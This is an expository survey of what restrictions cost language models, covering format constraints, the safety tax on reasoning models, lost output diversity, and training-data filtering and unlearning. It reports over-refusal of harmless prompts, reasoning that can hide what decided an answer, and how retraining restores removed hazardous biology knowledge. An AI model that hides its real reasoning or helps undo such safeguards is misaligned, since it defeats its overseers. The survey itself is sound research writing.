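Many restrictions on writing are unrelated to safety. Other software often has to read a model's answer, so developers ask for a format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. They can enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that requiring models to answer in a set format made their reasoning worse, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. On grade-school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% in plain text to 23% in a particular JSON layout. However, about 60% of its JSON answers didn't parse, so much of the drop may reflect broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasons. It was in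 effect answering without reasoning first, so the theory would predict a poor score. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't among the options.

Will Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed these results on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post, calls the reply compelling and says it objects mainly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons, and the use of another language model to extract the answers. But as its title suggests, the post doesn't conclude that structured outputs are harmless.

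In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), most of the accuracy lost to format requirements came from asking for the format in the prompt rather than from enforcing it. For six open-weight models, which anyone can download, asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. When the models answered in plain text and then converted the answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in only 2. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format without enforcement.

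Enforcing a constraint can even make a correct answer more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, a wrong but properly formatted answer 0.3, and an unreadable answer 0.1. Blocking the unreadable answer raises the probability of the correct one to 0.6/0.9, about 0.67. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved that with the prompt and the reasoning held fixed, blocking tokens can't make a correct answer less likely if the constraint allows it. In their experiments, enforcing both the format and a simple fact about the answer, such as its having exactly four letters, consistently beat the same prompt without enforcement. The ban on 9,000 of 10,000 plans helped for the same reason.

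Nguyen and colleagues found that requiring models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model and on how elaborate the format is. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models hard maths problems and a long JSON template to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the template. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because it ran out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%, and quadrupling the token limit didn't remove the loss. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with JSON, probably because their layout was much simpler.

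Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, so a required format hurts when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. In support, Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96% to 91% on problems from the AIME mathematics contest. But Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well on the hard problems in free text, so the main evidence that Sonnet had spare capacity is that the template didn't hurt it. The pattern also reverses on some tasks. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that when models had to produce data objects, enforcing the format helped weaker models and hurt some stronger ones, including a 405-billion-parameter model that fell from 92.5% to 35%.

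A format limits a model more fundamentally if it leaves no room for reasoning. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) proved that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning beforehand, can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. One example is a grammar that allows only the answers "cup 1" to "cup 5" in a puzzle about swapping cups. The answer is as short for a million swaps as for ten, so the model gets no extra passes through its layers to work out the longer sequence.

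*CRANE* addresses this by adding rules to the grammar that permit reasoning before the answer. The model can then write out the order after each swap, and the software still receives a cup number in the right form. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the format applies only after that. Fan had models reason first and fill in the template afterwards, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Developers can therefore control the form of an answer completely, with little loss of accuracy, if they don't constrain the reasoning that precedes it.

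### Shorter and more readable reasoning

Models often write more reasoning than they need. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to use at most five words for each reasoning step. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 95% with ordinary reasoning of about 205 tokens and 91% with drafts of about 44. It scored 53% when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These problems take several steps in order, but the model can write those steps without full sentences.

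Removing the reasoning steps themselves can reduce accuracy far more. Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answers to hard maths problems through a function call, a structured message to another program. In practice the model wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When Lee and colleagues made GPT-5.4-nano answer in XML, a data format, its answers became much shorter, some contained only a statement that it would solve the problem, and its accuracy on competition maths fell by 59 points.

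Lee and colleagues also compared about 110,000 pairs of answers, one in free text and one in a required format. Correct free-text answers became wrong in the required format least often when the two answers were about the same length. When the formatted answer was far shorter or longer, more than 40% of the correct answers became wrong. This is a correlation, and some questions may cause both the difference in length and the mistakes.

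Developers who want to oversee a model may care more about whether they can read its reasoning than about its length. The example of the five cups gives a rough idea of how much longer readable reasoning would be. A model with a private symbol for each of the 120 possible orders could record the order after each swap in one token, while a readable list takes at least five words. Readable notes would be about five times as long, but the model could still solve the same problems. This might not hold for ideas that people have no words for.

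Few direct measurements exist. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025), the chain of thought mixed languages. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported a slight loss of performance. In one condition of Fan's experiments, models had to explain their understanding of the problem, the known values, their approach and their checks in ordinary prose. Compared with a short request to think step by step, this lowered Sonnet's score by 0.3 points, Haiku's by 8 and GPT-4o-mini's by about 9. Those figures are for one demanding style of explanation. The models used it only because the prompt asked for it, and training might reduce the loss.

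None of these figures includes any loss in problem-solving performance from making the reasoning honest. A model can write a clear explanation that omits what decided its answer, and penalties on written reasoning may encourage it to do so.

### Restrictions that help a search

A language model searching among plans may benefit from considering fewer of them, although, unlike a chess program using alpha-beta pruning, it can rarely be sure that the plans it discards don't matter.

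Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, tested this with the board game Risk. A language model turned a player's description of a strategy into pairs of an intention, such as reinforcing a border, and a rule that a program could check, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. The search then added only moves that satisfied the current rule. The researchers judged the results by how far the troop placements were from the player's own. With GPT-4.1, this distance fell from 0.76 for ordinary search to 0.51.

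Narrowing the search also saved time. In a test on 100 examples, applying the rules during the search took 9.8 seconds on average, while generating candidates and then filtering them took 13.6. The gains in accuracy on other tasks were mostly smaller. GPT-4.1 improved from 65.1% to 70.2% on graduate-level science questions, but only from 95.0% to 96.2% on grade-school maths.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement in Risk came from the rules. When Alrashedy and colleagues removed them but kept the intentions, the distance rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Removing both raised it to 0.79, so either one alone seems to produce most of the improvement. The rules also excluded some good moves. One player described the yellow continent as a starting point and spread 14 troops over five territories, but the system put all 14 on a single yellow territory.

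Unlike a safety ban, the rules came from the player's own strategy, so they mostly removed moves the player didn't want anyway.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a discarded branch contained the solution. In one of its examples, the player has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose a language model gives 82 points to starting with 4 + 8, 80 to 8 ÷ 4, and 76 to 8 ÷ 8. Only 8 ÷ 8 leads to a solution (8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24), so a program that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps will miss it.

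Asking the model to score each step repeatedly doesn't help if its judgement is consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues tested this on route-planning problems with 50 cities, at choices where the best next city wasn't the nearest one. Keeping only the four highest-scoring candidates discarded the best city 64% of the time, even after averaging 16 scores for each candidate.

Their method, PAC-CF, measures how misleading the scores tend to be and prunes accordingly. The researchers first run the original search on practice problems and check which steps led to a solution. Whenever the candidates included such a step, they record the gap between the highest score among the steps that led to a solution and the highest score overall. In the number puzzle, that gap is 6. They take the largest gap from each problem and choose a threshold that covers about 95% of these gaps. With 99 practice problems,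 the threshold is the 95th smallest gap.

If a new problem is of the same kind as the practice problems, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 95% chance that the gap is within the threshold. In later searches, the program discards a step only if its score is more than the threshold below the highest score. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it keeps at least one step towards a solution at every such choice.

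The guarantee applies to the path the original search would have taken, and pruning can change that path. It also holds only if the original search would have come across a step leading to a solution. Developers have to recalibrate for a different model or kind of task. With a limit of 500 requests per problem, PAC-CF used about 9% fewer requests and 10% fewer tokens across three kinds of task. Overall success didn't clearly change, though it fell by 1.8 points on the number puzzle.

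Developers could test a safety restriction in a similar way, by counting how many solved problems it would have made unsolvable. They could then estimate what share of similar problems it would make unsolvable. But they may want an advanced agent mainly for problems unlike any that people have solved, and a 95% guarantee from practice problems wouldn't apply to those.

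## What does safety training cost in accuracy and range of ideas?

A required format affects a model only while the requirement applies, but safety training changes the model's weights and can affect everything it does. Developers typically show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. Those examples don't involve algebra, but the model uses the same weights to refuse requests and to do algebra, so training it to refuse can make it worse at algebra.

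Researchers began measuring this alignment tax in language models in 2021. Askell, Bai and colleagues found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that mild interventions, such as a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, did not make large models perform worse. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that GPT-3 got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, when they trained it using people's ratings of its answers. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in removed much of the loss. Both papers predate the first model trained to reason at length, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

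### The safety tax on reasoning models

The term "safety tax" comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to reason at length. That training had raised the model's average accuracy on three tests from 40.76% to 63.40%, but it had also raised the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

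Huang and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the examples five times. One copy learned from SafeChain, a dataset in which each refusal follows long reasoning about the request. Another learned from DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!"

| s1.1-32B | Competition maths (AIME24) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Mixed maths (MATH500) | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
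|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| Or short fixed refusals | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

Only ten minutes of training on the short refusals, using eight processors, removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. The model probably learned from the fixed sentence to cut its reasoning short, including on maths problems.

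Training on reasoned refusals lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points. Three AIME24 problems account for almost half of that loss, because the test has only 30 problems and makes up a third of the average. The drop on MATH500, from 458 correct answers to 437, is harder to attribute to chance. But reasoned refusals aren't necessarily the better choice, because about half of the harmful answers remained.

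The harmful answers also vary in seriousness. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful question is what the "f word" is in Spanish. The original model worked it out, and the copy trained on short refusals declined to answer. The copy trained on reasoned refusals still tried to answer but could no longer find the word.

An earlier paper, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reported instead that training two small DeepSeek models on its dataset made them safer and preserved their performance on six maths and coding tests. It also found that forcing these models to skip their reasoning made them safer without any training, but that gives up the advantage of a reasoning model.

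The results may conflict because a larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resemble what other DeepSeek models would write anyway. In support of this, Huang and colleagues found that after training on SafeChain, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, while s1.1-32B lost 7.07. Another possible reason is that they used only 1,000 of SafeChain's examples, all of them harmful requests. A model that practises only refusing may change more than one that sees a mixture.

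Another possible reason SafeChain barely reduced the DeepSeek models' accuracy is that it changed the models little. In the 32-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two sets of harmful requests and found that SafeChain raised its share of safe responses only from 52% to 59%. The two groups both found almost no loss of accuracy on DeepSeek's models, so they disagree less than it first appears.

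Safety training can also reduce accuracy without making a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a third model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on GPQA fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made a model less safe, and that safety training then made it worse at reasoning. They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train a model first to reason and then to refuse. But their results look a lot like forgetting. Neural networks often get worse at an old task while learning a new one if they are no longer trained on the old one. Forgetting of this kind would not show that reasoning and safety are incompatible.

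The mathematics of training shows when learning one thing has to damage another. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. The *gradient* of an error is the direction in which that error rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety error, g_r the gradient of the reasoning error, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A safety step moves the parameters by −ηg_s, and to first order this changes the reasoning error by

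−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the safety step improves reasoning as well. If it is zero, the step leaves reasoning alone. Safety training damages reasoning, to first order, only when the inner product is negative.

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², removes the part of the safety gradient that causes the damage. Whenever the inner product is negative, the method replaces g_s with

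g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which is the closest direction to g_s that doesn't increase the reasoning error to first order.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). The inner product of the gradients is −0.6, so with a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary safety step increases the reasoning error by 0.006. Subtracting −0.6 × (1, 0) from the safety gradient leaves (0, 0.8). A step that uses this new gradient has no first-order effect on the reasoning error.

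The corrected step also reduces the safety error by less, 0.0064 instead of 0.01, so the developers need roughly 1.6 times as many steps to make the same progress. The added training time is finite. But if the safety gradient had been (−1, 0), directly opposite to the reasoning gradient, the correction would have reduced the step to zero, and no small step could have improved safety without harming reasoning. A real incompatibility between the two would appear this way during training.

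The conflict in real models seems to be much weaker than that. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared a direction associated with refusing and a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning, both in the internal activity of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the middle and later layers, the two were consistently but only slightly opposed, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude (1 would mean directly opposed). If training gradients conflicted that weakly, the correction would preserve 1 − 0.13², or about 98%, of the progress on safety. This estimate is only suggestive, because the paper measured directions in the models' activity rather than training gradients.

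The correction is exact only for infinitely small steps. Sun and colleagues prove that the total loss of reasoning is at most

(L/2) Σ η²‖g̃_s + βg_r‖²

where g̃_s is the corrected safety gradient, β is the weight on the reasoning gradient, which they train on at the same time, and L measures how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. If the developers halve the learning rate and take twice as many steps, each term falls to about a quarter of its size and the limit roughly halves. However, nobody knows L for a large model, so the formula doesn't give developers a number they can rely on.

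In practice, developers have to estimate g_r from a sample of problems, so the method protects only the abilities that the sample covers. Before calculating g_r, Sun and colleagues also discard the reasoning problems that conflict most with safety. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but it gives the least protection to the reasoning abilities that conflict most with safety.

The tests of SAVeR² used three DeepSeek models. The safety score is the average of eight measures, some of which check whether both the reasoning and the answer were safe. The capability score is the average of five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge.

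| DeepSeek model | Safety before | Safety after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 60.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

(Sun and colleagues print 65.80 as the 14-billion-parameter model's original safety score, but its eight measures average 60.80.)

So the models became far safer with almost no change in average capability, though scores on some tests fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.76% to 33.73% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test with 166 problems, but its scores on two tests of professional work fell by less than half a point.

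It isn't clear how much of this success came from the gradient correction. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.06% to 90.60% on MATH500 and by only two problems on LiveCodeBench. The models also practised reasoning during safety training, which probably offset some of the damage. A stricter test would compare the models with copies that got the same reasoning practice but no safety training.

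Ordinary reinforcement learning for safety also reduced capability much less than Huang and colleagues' short refusals did. In the same comparison, a standard method with a single safety reward lowered capability by 3.75 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.86 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. Both models ended up less safe than with SAVeR², so these figures don't compare the two methods at equal levels of safety.

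Refusals of harmless requests account for much of the remaining downside of SAVeR². Sun and colleagues measured these refusals with questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen process. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of them before SAVeR² and 47.67% after. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.33% and made the model slightly less safe, although their table lists the same safety results for it as for the version that refused 47.67%.

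Most users ask questions like these only occasionally, so they would see far fewer refusals than that. But a maths test can't detect such refusals, and a refusal is no more useful to the person asking than a wrong answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

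### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the safety tax mainly to the wording of the training examples. Developers usually get example refusals from another model or from people. A model that learns to imitate these refusals also picks up an unfamiliar writing style, which may disrupt its reasoning on every other subject.

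Their remedy is to have the model rewrite the examples before it learns from them. They ask it to restate each piece of safety reasoning in its own words, then do the same for the refusal. A filter catches rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the instructions, and replaces them with the original text.

Rewriting the examples prevented much of the loss in accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 originally averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. Training on the unmodified DirectRefusal examples raised safe responses to 99.5% but cut accuracy to 18.5%. With rewritten examples, safe responses reached 96.3% and accuracy was 48.7%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the unmodified examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

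R1-ACT, a dataset in which the model assesses each request before answering, gives a fairer comparison because the average safety score was 98.4% with or without rewriting. Accuracy was 21.1% with the original examples and 42.3% with rewritten ones. So rewriting avoided more than half of the original accuracy loss without reducing safety on these tests. It helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

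Xie and colleagues also varied the proportion of rewritten examples among 600 training examples. As that proportion rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers became more like those it gave before safety training. But a separate experiment that appears to have used the same training on 600 original examples found an accuracy of 16.4% rather than 29.0%, so individual figures may be quite noisy.

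In one version of the experiment, Xie and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples. Accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%, and safety was 98.7%. This is close to a counterexample to the claim that safety training must reduce accuracy. But the comparison is odd, because the same method with the original examples did not change the model's score on any of the three safety tests.

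Very little training may be enough to make a model refuse. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its safety from 38.3% to 89.3%. Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous about weapons, fraud and everything else in the tests, so the model must already have known most of this.

Ten examples don't teach a model when to answer as well as the full safety dataset does. On a set of harmless questions, the original model refused none, while a copy trained on ten harmful requests from R1-ACT refused 56%. A copy trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples, which include harmless requests that the model should answer, refused only 19%.

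### Fewer different answers

Most of these tests ask for one right answer, but Deutsch objected to restricting a mind because of the ideas it would never consider. A model might keep its accuracy on the tests while losing most of its unusual answers.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for such a loss in Llama 3.1. They compared the base model, which had learned only to predict text, with four versions that Meta and other developers had trained further to be helpful and safe. They first asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly across the range. The trained versions strongly favoured 7, as people do, and Meta's version gave it most of the time.

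When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the trained models spread their answers much more evenly, but they avoided repeats, and most often their lists had none. A truly random list has no repeats with probability 11!/11^10, or about 1 in 650.

Unpredictability matters more in a game against an opponent. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move and played to beat the most likely one. The larger base model lost by 15 percentage points (its loss rate minus its win rate), and its trained versions lost by 21 to 50. In a hiding game, a perfectly random player would win by 71 points. The base model won by 51, one trained version won by 6, and the others lost by 30 or more.

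An agent that can run code could call a random number generator. West and Potts also point out that losing the ability to act randomly might be good for safety, since agents use unpredictable strategies mostly in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. A predictable agent is easier for an overseer to anticipate, just as a predictable player is easier for an opponent to anticipate in rock paper scissors, so the loss of ability may itself help the people in control.

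They also held poetry contests on four topics, in which people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This is limited evidence, with only five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on people's preferences might make a model's writing more conventional.

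This sameness extends across companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that a wide range of models gave highly similar responses to open-ended requests. A user who asks several models for ideas may therefore get fewer different ideas than expected.

### Is safety training the cause?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage, and generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task. They mainly measured how much those answers differed in meaning.

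The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Training on preferences between answers removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. A version that doesn't reason before answering learned from more varied sources. It lost 38% of the original variety in the imitation stage and 23% in the preference stage. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reasoning version's early drop to its learning from only two models, a cause unrelated to forbidding ideas.

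Some of the lost variety was useless because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, 57–64% on the maths tests, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For stories, where there is no correct answer, the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

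Losing variety among correct answers can matter when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while another always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 20% on average and the second solves 60%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first solves about 97% on average (1 − 0.8^16), while the second still solves 60%.

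Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This training rewarded correctness, not safety, so optimisation can narrow what a model tries even when nobody is restricting it. In Olmo 3 the effect was small. On a coding test, the reasoning version scored 87.7% with a single attempt, against 81.2% for the other version, but 95.7% against 98.2% with 16 attempts.

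A standard formula helps to explain which rewards narrow a model's answers. Preference training usually balances an answer's reward r against a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

A slight preference in the rewards can make one kind of output almost vanish. Suppose a model writes pleasant poems and original poems equally often before training, and training gives them rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. If the penalty β is 0.02, pleasant poems become e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, times as likely as original ones. If β is 0.1, they become only about 2.7 times as likely.

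Now suppose the reward depends only on safety, with 1 for any harmless answer and 0 for any harmful one. The formula multiplies the probability of every harmless answer by the same number, so their relative probabilities stay the same. In this ideal case, safety training removes harmful answers without narrowing the rest. Real safety training departs from this when it rewards a particular style of caution, or when it has the model imitate one fixed refusal, as DirectRefusal does. Deutsch could also object that some harmful ideas lead to harmless ones, which the formula leaves out because it treats each answer separately.

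Karouzos and colleagues found some evidence that the kind of reward affects how much variety a model keeps. They examined Olmo 3 models that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference training. These models kept 93% of the original variety on average, with 99% for the model rewarded for following instructions and 88% for the ones rewarded for working code. But they solved only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning version. They may have kept their variety mostly because the training hadn't changed them much.

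None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety training. To do that, researchers would need to train copies of one model separately for safety, correctness and popularity, then count the different good ideas each copy produces. On present evidence, narrow imitation and small differences in reward explain most of the lost variety, and safety training probably contributes when it involves either of these.

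The missing answers may also be recoverable. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored some layers of trained models to the weights they had before that training. Across three families of models, this substantially increased the variety of answers to creative, open-ended and reasoning tasks, while quality stayed high. Anyone using this method on a safety-trained model would need to check that restoring the layers hadn't undone the safety training.

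Developers can also reward variety directly. The training method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a model for producing different answers, but only if they are good enough, so the model can't earn the reward with nonsense. The model learns to vary its answers when the prompt contains a special token, so developers can include the token only when they want a wide range of ideas.

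## Can particular knowledge or thoughts be kept out of a capable model?

Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has. Developers can also remove documents about a subject from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. If this worked perfectly, the model would be ignorant of that subject and as capable as usual at everything else.

### Filtering the training data

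In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without certain kinds of biology. They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To test for that knowledge safely, they used exam questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. About 8% of the documents contained enough of them to be flagged, and the strictest version of the filter discarded all of these. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

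The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the exam, where they couldn't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. But they note that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect, and their models were weak even for their size.

The filtered models' ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker who had the right text could train for longer. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard that text is to collect. The dataset and exam that O'Brien and colleagues used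 cost over $200,000 to build, according to their creators.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model whose size they give only as "medium". Its score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, didn't fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on the dangerous subjects, so this is weak evidence about more capable models.

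Chen and colleagues also found that it's hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. One of their classifiers was the best at sorting harmful from harmless documents that a language model had written for the purpose. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of the dangerous subjects than a model trained with no filtering.

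Other companies have published less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of the companies that mentioned such filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how they had evaluated the result.

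### Knowledge that developers can delete

A training-data filter has to keep or discard whole documents, but a doctor's biography may contain a few paragraphs of biology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on all the documents but confined its knowledge of one subject to a part of the network that they could delete afterwards.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process the result, for biology. When training on articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set the reserved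 parameters to zero.

This method can work even when some of the biology text is unlabelled. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology passage mostly changes those parts. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Less knowledge leaked outside the reserved parts in larger models than in smaller ones, though the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

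Cloud and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), using a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They reserved part of the network for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After they retrained the model on virology, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on weapons-related biology, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

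Shilov and colleagues estimate that their deletion method needs about 5% or 6% more computing power, which is a small alignment tax. The loss of related knowledge is harder to avoid. A model trained without only the biology articles was worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything. Removing the articles on those subjects too made it worse still. The deletion method left the model better at the related subjects than this stricter filter did, and with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. But medicine depends on biology, so a model that knows no biology will probably be worse at medicine whatever method developers use.

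Developers can remove knowledge from a finished model by *unlearning*, or retraining it until it no longer shows that knowledge. The results don't last as well. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, which deletes parts of the model, with RMU, a leading unlearning technique, by training both models on biology again. The RMU model returned to an ordinary model's level in 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. The model with the deleted parts took 350 steps, the same as a model trained with the stricter filter.

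O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with *circuit breaking*, which retrains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. At first it worked about as well as filtering. But further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect, even though that training wasn't meant to restore the dangerous knowledge. This suggests that circuit breaking had left much of the knowledge in place and only made it harder to reach. Testing a model straight after unlearning may therefore greatly overstate how much it has lost.

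Circuit breaking did better than filtering in one test, in which O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to a biology question. The filtered models used the passage and did well, while the models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't. No defence they tried, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, worked when they retrained a model and also gave it the passage.

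The filtered models' success on this test shows that they could still understand and use biology they had never learned. That ability makes filtering a weaker control, because an agent that can search the web can look up whatever the filter removed. A company that runs its own model could restrict access to the missing knowledge by giving only trusted researchers a database of it, or a version of Shilov and colleagues' model with the reserved parts still in place.

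### Rebuilding a missing idea

A capable agent might also work out a missing idea from the ideas it still has. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument about deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), but it applies to any idea that would help an agent reach its goal.

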